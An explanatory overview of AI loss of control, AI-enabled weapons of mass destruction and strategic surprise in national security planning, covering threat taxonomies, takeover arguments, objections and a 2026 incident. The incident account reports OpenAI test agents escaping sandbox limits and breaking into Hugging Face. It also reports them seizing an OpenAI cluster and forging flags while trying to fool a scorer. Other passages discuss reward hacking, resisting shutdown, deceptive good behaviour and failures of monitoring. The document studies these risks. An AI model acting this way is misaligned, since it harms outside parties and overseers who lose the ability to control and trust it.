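# Loss of control, AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction and strategic surprise in national security planning

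## The three threats and how planners came to group them

Loss of control, AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction and strategic surprise are three ways advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to a national or global catastrophe. Writers on national security, most of them American, often discuss the three together. All three could do harm on a scale that only national governments can respond to, and all depend heavily on how fast AI improves.

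Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In a small example from 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as SiliconANGLE reported.

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fear is that AI will help more people build them by explaining the steps or doing part of the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports that Stanford researchers showed how AI-assisted design could produce new phages, viruses that attack bacteria. That work was peaceful, but similar methods might one day help someone design a virus that attacks people.

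Strategic surprise is an unforeseen event or capability that changes a state's security before the state can adapt. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described a hypothetical case to a Senate subcommittee in which a leading laboratory announces that its next model can do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He told the senators that such a model could badly disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*).

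### Terms for AI systems

An AI model is a program that a developer trains on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The developer of an open-weight model lets the public download its weights, and afterward cannot withdraw the model or monitor its use.

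An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, over many steps with little human input. Researchers often describe agents by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, usually inside a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and add safeguards such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way round those safeguards.

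An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or operators intend. Such a system is not necessarily out of control, since its operators may notice the fault and switch it off. Mitre treats loss of control as the extreme case of misalignment, where pursuing its objectives gives a system an incentive to resist being turned off.

In the debate about weapons, uplift is how much AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. Much of the argument over uplift concerns how far an AI model can make up for a lack of this knowledge.

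Mitre uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The US government uses a similar term more broadly. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", in two words, in official communications. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI. That definition, set out in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, so it would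 include a spam filter. An American official who refers to super intelligence may therefore just mean AI in general.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

Much of the public argument about AI risk concerns human extinction, while most national security planning deals with smaller threats. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers tried to separate the two in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They complained that people used "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, and that threats of direct concern to governments were overlooked amid two louder debates, one about bias and discrimination in present AI systems and the other about extinction.

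Their scale rests on a state's ability to respond. An emergency calls for local crisis management and a disaster for a regional response. A catastrophe demands the highest levels of the state, which at first cannot manage the effects or mismanages them, and it causes large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state's ability to respond and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. (Other writers define existential risk a little more widely, as extinction or any permanent loss of humanity's prospects.)

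If severity is defined by response, the same accident could be a disaster in a well-prepared country and a catastrophe in a badly prepared one. Drexel and Withers draw on this when they call China an especially likely origin of AI catastrophes, citing its record of crisis mismanagement and its censorship of information about accidents. The definition also means that planners can reduce an accident's severity before they know what the accident will be, by preparing a better response.

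Drexel and Withers argued that catastrophic risks deserve priority because they are less speculative than existential ones and because many are variants of dangers that the US government already ranks high, including biological attack and nuclear escalation. They also judged, in June 2024, that deep learning systems did not yet significantly alter existing catastrophic risks in any one domain. That judgement holds less well now, at least for cyber attack. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", and by May it had limited the release. Anthropic was describing its own model, but the limited release gives the claim some support, because companies rarely hold back a product they could sell.

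Loss of control is the hardest of the three threats to place on the scale, since it could fall almost anywhere. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides it into degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event in their Strategic National Risk Assessment.
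- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, though possible.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

Bounded loss of control corresponds roughly to a catastrophe in the CNAS sense, and strict loss of control to an existential event. The distinction also matters politically, because an administration can reject talk of extinction and still plan for AI systems that people fail to control. In an interview published on 3 October 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed AI leaders' warnings of existential risk as alarmist and unhelpful, according to Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Twelve days later, a White House task force agreed to commission a study whose subjects include "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force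 gets to work*).

### Why planners sort threats at all

National security analysts commonly break a risk into parts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* applies the standard formula to AI:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat means the actors who could do harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses in technology, institutions or infrastructure that let them succeed. Consequence means the resulting harm, including casualties and long-term damage to institutions. Because risk is the product of the three, a government can lower it by reducing any one of them, and a capable enemy poses little risk to a target with no weakness.

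The formula fits AI-enabled weapons well. A group with hostile intent gains capability from an AI model, finds a gap in the controls on dangerous materials, and kills people. For strategic surprise, the threat is usually a rival state, and much of the vulnerability is the victim's own slowness. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, made this point in a paper described in Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security*. They argued that American defence planning assumes technology will progress on predictable timelines, and that AI may move too fast for it.

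Loss of control fits the formula less well, because the formula starts from an actor with intentions, and here the actor may be the AI system itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short guide for policymakers, suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy whether the relevant actor is a human, a human working with AI, or an autonomous AI system, and whether the main worry is accident, misuse or loss of control. The answers would show when two officials who agree that "AI risk" is high want quite different policies.

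The practical reason for sorting threats is that someone has to be responsible for each one. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) use pandemics as a model in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. The United States has an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which detects biological threats, makes sure that plans exist for specific ones and keeps the President informed. Wasil and colleagues found no comparable plans for AI emergencies, and the government's National Preparedness Report left out AI risk. They recommended a dedicated emergency unit, a clearer division of responsibility among agencies, and agreed triggers for starting a response plan.

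Those triggers differ from threat to threat. The Federation's guide recommends that governments track a few early indicators, including how long AI systems can work on their own, how much they contribute to research, and whether they have new dual-use capabilities (those with both civilian and harmful uses). Growing autonomy is most relevant to loss of control, and dual-use biology is most relevant to weapons. Faster AI-enabled research in a rival country would matter most for strategic surprise, and detecting it is largely a job for intelligence agencies. The countermeasures also differ. Hendrycks and colleagues would try to keep weapons from terrorists by tracking AI chips, protecting model weights from theft and having AI companies build in safeguards against malicious use. They would rely on the threat of sabotage to deter rival states.

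How planners group threats also determines who gets money, and the sums can be small. The Commerce Department centre that assesses the safety of new AI models receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

Sorting AI risks into separate threats can leave no institution responsible for the ways they combine. Most government institutions cover a single sector or policy area, as the Federation's guide notes, and AI risks cut across those boundaries. Drexel and Withers add that the weaknesses they catalogue are most likely to lead to catastrophe when they combine.

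### Four lists and no standard one

No agreed official list consists of exactly these three threats. The grouping is a rough common denominator of lists that various people drew up for different purposes. The longest of the four compared here is the one that Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd published in February 2025 and that Mitre took to the Senate the next month. It names five problems that AGI would pose:

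1. Wonder weapons: a sudden breakthrough gives one side a decisive advantage, for example a cyber strike so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate in kind.
2. Systemic shifts: AI changes the balance of power more broadly, for example by tipping the contest between forces that hide and forces that look for them.
3. Empowered nonexperts: AI serves as a "malicious mentor" that takes an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon, such as virulent malware.
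4. Artificial entities: an AI system gains enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right, for example by breaking out of its confinement and operating across cyberspace.
5. Instability: the race to build AGI itself raises the danger of war, for example when a state misjudges a rival's progress and strikes first.

Hendrycks and colleagues, writing in the same year, group threats by adversary into rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. Wasil and colleagues chose three emergencies to test the federal government: an AI system that escapes control after speeding up AI research, a foreign actor who steals a powerful model's weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The White House task force of October 2026 chose three areas to study. The table compares all four groupings with the three threats.

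| Source | Loss of control | AI-enabled WMD | Strategic surprise | Outside the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Loss of control | Biological weapons proliferation | Absent | Theft of model weights |
| Mitre | Artificial entities | Empowered nonexperts | Wonder weapons; systemic shifts; instability | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Loss of control | Terrorism | Part of strategic competition | Economic competition |
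| White House task force, from Gold | Model control and accountability | Biosecurity and dual-use applications | Absent | Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection |

Loss of control and the spread of weapons appear in every row, though under names that differ in scope. "Terrorism" in *Superintelligence Strategy* includes both bioweapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while the task force lists cybersecurity separately. "Model control and accountability" is broad enough to cover both a company's responsibility for a faulty product and an AI system that nobody can stop.

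Strategic surprise has no consistent place in these groupings. Mitre's list spreads it across three different problems. A wonder weapon is a surprise in the ordinary sense, because it arrives before anyone can counter it. A systemic shift may take years, and it harms the state that adopts AI late. Mitre cites the history of military innovation to argue that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. Instability may require no new capability, since a false belief about a rival's progress could start a conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase "strategic surprise" when discussing superweapons, which they place within competition between states.

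We can only infer why two of the lists omit it. Wasil and colleagues were looking for time-sensitive emergencies that the federal government could detect and respond to, and a slow loss of position to a rival doesn't fit that description well. Their case of stolen weights comes closest, because a thief would gain in a day what the developer took years to build. Jay Clayton, who heads the White House task force, said its purpose was partly to ensure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence". The administration seems to regard a rival's advance as a contest to win, which would explain why it is not among the risks to study.

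The lists also mix different kinds of thing. Loss of control is an event, terrorism is a kind of attacker, biosecurity is a policy field, and the theft of weights is a step towards later harm. If a foreign group stole a model and used it to design a pathogen, the incident would belong under three of these headings, and anyone adding up risks or budgets across the lists would count it more than once.

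Other lists differ. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a Canadian think tank, has six entries, including national decline from adopting AI too slowly and the displacement of human decision-making from adopting it too much. The American task force has more than one scheme. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter is organized by economic sector and covers financial services, energy, transportation, agriculture and emergency services, with biosecurity and the water supply added.

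People who use the same label for a threat may also picture it differently. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners, conducted with support from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In the foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute that ran the survey, write that respondents could not agree on what form a loss of control would take or whether anyone would see it before it mattered.

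## How people could lose control of AI systems

Most accounts of how people could lose control of AI run through the same five steps. Training produces a system that pursues something other than what its developers intended. The system is capable enough for this to matter. It has access to tools, money or infrastructure. People fail to notice the problem, or they notice and cannot stop it. Harm follows. ("Pursues" describes behaviour here: the system picks actions that lead towards some outcome, whether or not it has anything like a desire.)

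All five steps have to happen, so their probabilities multiply. If each had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 17%. Planners can therefore reduce the total risk by lowering the probability of whichever step they can most easily influence. But the steps also make one another more likely, because a more capable system is harder to monitor and operators tend to give more access to a system that has performed well.

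| Step | What has to be true | What would break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended aim | Training instils an aim that developers did not intend, and their tests miss it | Training that reliably instils the intended aim |
| Capability | The system can carry out long plans against human opposition | Progress stalls, or developers hold it back |
| Access | Operators grant the system tools and permissions, or it gets them by hacking or persuasion | Narrow permissions and secure computers |
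| Failed oversight | Monitors miss the behaviour, or stopping it costs too much | Reliable monitoring, and someone with the authority and means to shut the system down |
| Harm | The system's actions hurt people or take decisions away from them on a large scale | Physical limits, backups and defences |

In his Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano made the fullest recent case that all this could happen. Christiano co-invented a standard method for training chatbots, led safety work at the US government's AI centre, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He and Wiblin published the lectures with a note that Christiano speaks only for himself.

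### From training to harm

Developers cannot determine a model's aims by inspecting its weights. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that programmers can usually trace and fix a fault in ordinary software, but there is no faulty line of code to find when a model threatens a reporter. Training can also change a model's behavior in areas unrelated to what it was trained on. After Owain Evans of Truthful AI gave a language model some narrow training, it praised dictators and offered malicious advice, according to BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*.

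A bad habit of this kind does not yet threaten human control. In *Joe Carlsmith — Preventing an AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith told Patel that he worries about systems that make plans and act on them, understand their own situation well enough to predict what each plan would lead to, and choose among plans by criteria that differ from what their developers wanted. Carlsmith added that asking a model about its values is a poor test, because developers have trained it to give the answers they like.

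In Apollo Research's playbook, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) include malfunctions as another possible trigger besides misalignment. They think malfunctions might still happen occasionally even if researchers solved misalignment.

Writers disagree about how capable an AI system would have to be for people to lose control of it. Some of those whom Stix and colleagues reviewed mean superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine". The answer depends largely on what the system has access to. A system that runs a power grid could do great damage with modest abilities, but one that can only chat would have to be exceptionally good at hacking or manipulating people.

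Stix and colleagues concentrate on access because researchers still understand little about which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They look at three things:

- Deployment context is the job and the setting, such as scheduling in a hospital.
- Affordances are the means a system has of affecting the world, such as an email account or a link to patient records.
- Permissions are what it may do with those means, such as reading records without changing them.

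Stix and colleagues mainly recommend least privilege, an old rule of computer security under which a system gets only the permissions its task requires. A company can apply it today without solving any scientific problem. But it makes the system less useful, and they expect economic and strategic pressure to push companies and governments towards broader access. They also warn that a future system might manipulate its users into granting it more access.

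Even if people notice that something is wrong, they may struggle to contain it. In a talk published as *video and transcript of presentation on existential risk*, Carlsmith compared the problem with a plane crash and a nuclear leak. Wreckage stays where it fell, and contamination spreads but does not try to spread or to obstruct the people cleaning it up, whereas a misaligned AI system might do both. Christiano raised a political difficulty in his second lecture, which BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports. A shutdown needs many people to agree, AI systems could disrupt their efforts to coordinate, and anyone who gives up AI while rivals keep it takes a risk.

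In Christiano's scenario, an AI system takes over one company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, in a snowball effect that ends with people displaced from power (El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026)). The system might use cyberattacks, manipulation, new weapons and hijacked robots.

### Three degrees of lost control

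Few cases would go that far. Apollo Research's three degrees, from deviation to strict loss of control, rest on two criteria. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Stix and colleagues drew the degrees from 12 scenarios in the literature, which they plotted on these two scales with economic impact as a stand-in for both. Three hypothetical cases show the difference:

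- **Deviation** (low severity, easy to contain). An agent with orders to tidy a company's files deletes its customer database, and staff restore the data from a backup.
- **Bounded loss of control** (high severity, hard but possible to contain). An agent copies itself onto thousands of poorly protected servers and disrupts hospitals and payments for weeks, until governments disconnect whole networks to remove it.
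- **Strict loss of control** (maximum severity, permanent). AI systems cause the extinction of humanity.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, and the scales run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units. The grading is still useful because existing definitions differ so widely. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal counts any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, would include most software faults. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, so an official using that definition might not identify a loss of control until it was too late to act.

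The three degrees do not cover human disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues exclude because it is so uncertain. People could live on in reasonable comfort under AI systems that they cannot remove, which would be permanent but would not be extinction. Christiano counts this as a takeover. By his definition, AI systems have taken over when they make the decisions on Earth that humans make now, and a president who wanted to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

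### Sudden and gradual loss

AI systems could escape human control suddenly, within days or months. Institutions could also lose control gradually, by handing one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer take those decisions back.

A benefits agency might let an AI system recommend decisions on claims. If the recommendations are good, officials may start approving them without reading them, and the agency may then stop hiring people who can assess a claim by hand. Ten years later, a minister who wants to change how the system weighs evidence could find that nobody at the agency understands it and that switching it off would stop payments to millions of people. This could happen without the system escaping or deceiving anyone, and each of the agency's choices may have been sensible at the time.

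*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how a whole society could lose control of AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI replaces people in those roles, people lose much of their leverage over these institutions. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, finds this more likely than a violent takeover. According to Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he is relatively unworried about extinction from rogue superintelligence and more concerned about a handful of companies wielding very powerful AI over an enfeebled public.

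Gradual loss of control calls for different precautions. Monitoring for deception would not catch it, but keeping trained staff and rehearsing manual operation might help. Gradual loss can also make a sudden loss more likely, because institutions give AI systems access when they hand over decisions to them. Stix and colleagues call this a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it.

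### Why a system might resist control

The argument for sudden loss has to explain why software would work against its operators at all. It has three premises.

**Many different goals give a system reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources.** Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of death, the robot has a reason to stay on, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are also useful for most goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

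A toy calculation shows where the idea gets its force. Suppose a system can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among *n* others. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of these outcomes highest, the chance that it prefers shutdown is

1 / (*n* + 1)

If an AI system's goals were random and it could choose between shutdown and nine other outcomes, the chance that it would prefer shutdown would be 10%, and lower if it had more options. But developers do not choose goals at random, and they can train a system to accept shutdown. The calculation also assumes that a system always pursues its preferred outcome, however long the plan. This assumption is most realistic for agents that work over long periods on ambitious tasks, which are also the agents that companies most want to build. A model that answers one question and stops has little use for money or computing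 power.

**Training rewards high scores rather than honest work.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a model raises its score by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes, training strengthens that habit too. Developers can penalise only the cheating they catch, and Christiano argues that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly.

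This premise makes the previous one more specific by identifying the system's goal as a high score. For a system that pursues its score, control of the scoring process is the most valuable resource, and people who might discover the cheating are an obstacle. Christiano said such a system would do better if people were distracted or if someone had tampered with everything they rely on. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing did part of this when they took over the computers that ran their own evaluation. In Wiblin's summary, they did not go on to treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim at a full takeover.

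Cohen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory in *The loss of control of AI*. An agent that maximises its long-term reward has an incentive to secure complete control over that reward if it can do so confidently, which means blocking human control. Cohen lists several remedies. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst about unfamiliar actions and so avoids them. An imitator does only what a human would do. A myopic agent considers only rewards in the near future, so it gains nothing from a long plan to seize power. All of these appear to make the system less capable, so he thinks countries would have to coordinate to prevent a race to the bottom.

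**Oversight weakens as systems outperform their overseers.** Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that Christiano helped invent, has people compare a model's answers and trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. Christiano expects the method to "break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He also predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow, so developers will need AI systems to check other AI systems.

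Companies' plans for this include having weaker models supervise stronger ones and reading the notes a model writes while it reasons. Christiano told his Toronto audience that nobody has yet shown these methods to be effective (Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*). Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is somewhat more hopeful. He told Reed (2026) that the leading companies' plans, which are broadly similar, could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Both men run organisations that research alternatives, so they have some interest in finding fault with current methods, though Christiano puts his own organisation's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

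### Christiano's estimates and their conditions

Christiano gives numbers for the argument, which are easy to misquote because each has its own condition. The first two rows of the table below come from the lectures. The others come from a podcast he recorded the same month, as quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate | Condition |
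|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Something like a coin flip | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| AI takeover | "Exceptionally high", with no number | Realistic policy responses |
| Loss of control within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None given |
| Loss of control within a year | Significantly more than 10% | Full speed, without precautions that would slow developers much |
| Superintelligence within a year | About one in three | Current path, with no slowdown |

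El Diario de Sonora reported the coin-flip odds without their condition, as though they were his forecast for the coming years. He hopes the probability is much lower, because he does not expect developers to take the very fastest path. But he sees a "high risk" of takeover within three years, with much of that risk towards the end of the period or beyond.

Christiano's numbers are judgements. He said that he has no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to count, and that someone else might say 10% or 90%. His one-year figures rest on different assumptions about whether developers slow down, so readers cannot divide one by another to find how dangerous he thinks superintelligence would be.

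Christiano long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). By September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This change of mind may be more informative than the figures, because a warning from someone who once expected a smoother course is harder to dismiss as habitual pessimism. Still, he attributes much of the change to the recent speed of AI progress, so his shorter forecasts depend heavily on that speed continuing.

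Other researchers estimate the chance of extinction, a narrower outcome. Antena 3 reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton called 10% a not unreasonable estimate. The AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible scenario for extinction in the near term, but he thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks and biological weapons.

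### Objections and replies

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, rejects the premise about instrumental goals. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Humans have that urge because they evolved as social primates, they wrote, and a machine would have it only if someone built it in. This answers the fear of robots that want to dominate, but not the case of the coffee robot, whose reason to stay on comes from its task. LeCun's stronger point is that engineers can build in guardrails that take priority over the task, though the premise about training casts doubt on whether they can do so reliably.

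LeCun has also long argued that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and lack a working model of the physical world. If he is right, Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is far too high, at least for current kinds of systems. The objection applies less to bounded loss of control, because breaking into computers does not require understanding the physical world as a person does, and AI agents have already done it.

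In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the arguments about access and oversight. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They argue that a new capability gives AI power in the world only when organisations adopt it, and that hospitals, banks and armies adopt risky tools cautiously. A system would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone gave it a major one, so a tendency to pursue goals in disastrous ways should show up early. They also argue that people can control a system without getting its aims right, since engineers already limit unreliable components with audits, monitoring, fail-safes and restricted permissions. Much future human work may consist of supervising AI.

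This view has a lot in common with Apollo Research's advice on access. It is persuasive about ordinary businesses but less so about AI companies, which use their newest models internally before anyone else adopts them. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore offers little protection against a failure that begins inside one of those companies. The trial period also works only if a system behaves the same way when the stakes rise, and a system that understood its situation could behave well in minor roles to get major ones. Evidence that advanced models consistently behave the same whether or not they detect a test would considerably strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's case.

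The cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman thinks people would manage to stop a dangerous system. He told Shapira, in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, that bad things can happen short of extinction, and that each one gives people a chance to learn and fight back. Shapira objected that he could not see who at the AI companies had the power to stop a system. Korman answered that another company might raise the alarm, and that the president could order a drone strike if the developer could no longer stop its own system. Cold Takes' *why would ai aim to defeat humanity* gives a reason to doubt that people would react in time: warning signs would probably come, but they could be confusing and come when companies had strong incentives to keep building. OpenAI's record in 2026 gives Korman some support, since it paused some of its training after incidents. But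 those incidents caused only what Christiano calls "very small-scale harms", and a pause is easiest when the system is not trying to prevent it.

Christiano's claim that one compromised company could lead to the loss of everything else is also a weak point here. Thezvi, who broadly agrees with him, suspects that many people do not believe it, and lists ways the process might stop. The system might get its high score and have no further use for the computers it had seized. It might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible. Any of these could happen even if the premises about training and oversight are true.

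In RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues examined what it would physically take for a hostile AI system to kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. This would be extremely hard because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 survivors. The researchers judged that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction, but they could not rule out extinction from engineered pathogens or from the mass production of gases that trap thousands of times more heat than carbon dioxide.

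They concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would need to have that objective, control key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people, and be able to keep running without human maintenance. Most accounts of takeover leave out the need for maintenance. A system that killed the people who run power stations would soon lose its own electricity, unless robots could do their work. The argument from instrumental goals therefore implies that even a hostile system would have a reason to keep many people alive until robots could replace them.

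The RAND study therefore weakens the case for expecting near-term extinction much more than the case for expecting loss of control. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, but his definition does not require anyone to die. Bounded loss of control requires even less, since it could happen without any intent to kill, robots to replace human workers, or victory over every government.

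## What tests and incidents show about loss of control

The best-documented case of AI agents acting against their developer's instructions is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. It went through all five steps from an unintended aim to actual harm, though the harm was limited. Other incidents became public that year, and a few controlled tests have tried to measure how often agents overstep their limits.

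### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI restarted a series of tests with ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can attack software. In each one, an agent must break into a program through one named flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days, and intended them to work separately and without open internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did not apply all the safeguards its public products have because it wanted to know what the models could do.

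Agents that were stuck on their exercises found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

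The main board began when an agent whose exercise had no solution asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. They still often coordinated badly. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before going ahead with a risky plan.

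The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. The company went to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On Apollo Research's scale, this looks like a deviation, because Hugging Face contained the attack within days and the published accounts describe no large losses, although the victim was an outside company that had no part in the test.

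OpenAI did not stop the attack. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and by early that morning all eleven main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these runs, but they do not know which one. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of one of its research clusters, a group of linked computers.

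OpenAI had several earlier chances to step in, as its own accounts show:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission and left each other messages | An internal team observed both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the internal server | An alert led staff to the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
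| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 13–19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |

In the causal chain, this is a failure of oversight, much of it human. The monitoring worked on 27 June, but people let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concluded that OpenAI had missed warnings and failed to act on them.

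OpenAI estimates that its present system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but no such monitor was running on these tests. The company made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitoring methods with hindsight, so the system might have performed worse at the time. An alert also helps only if someone with the authority to stop a test does so.

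### What the agents were after

Claims about what an agent knew or believed rest on the notes that models write as they reason. In this case, the notes show agents working hard on problems that many of them had correctly judged impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the named flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

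The agents could have got full marks without breaking into Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises, and they could have submitted them then. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

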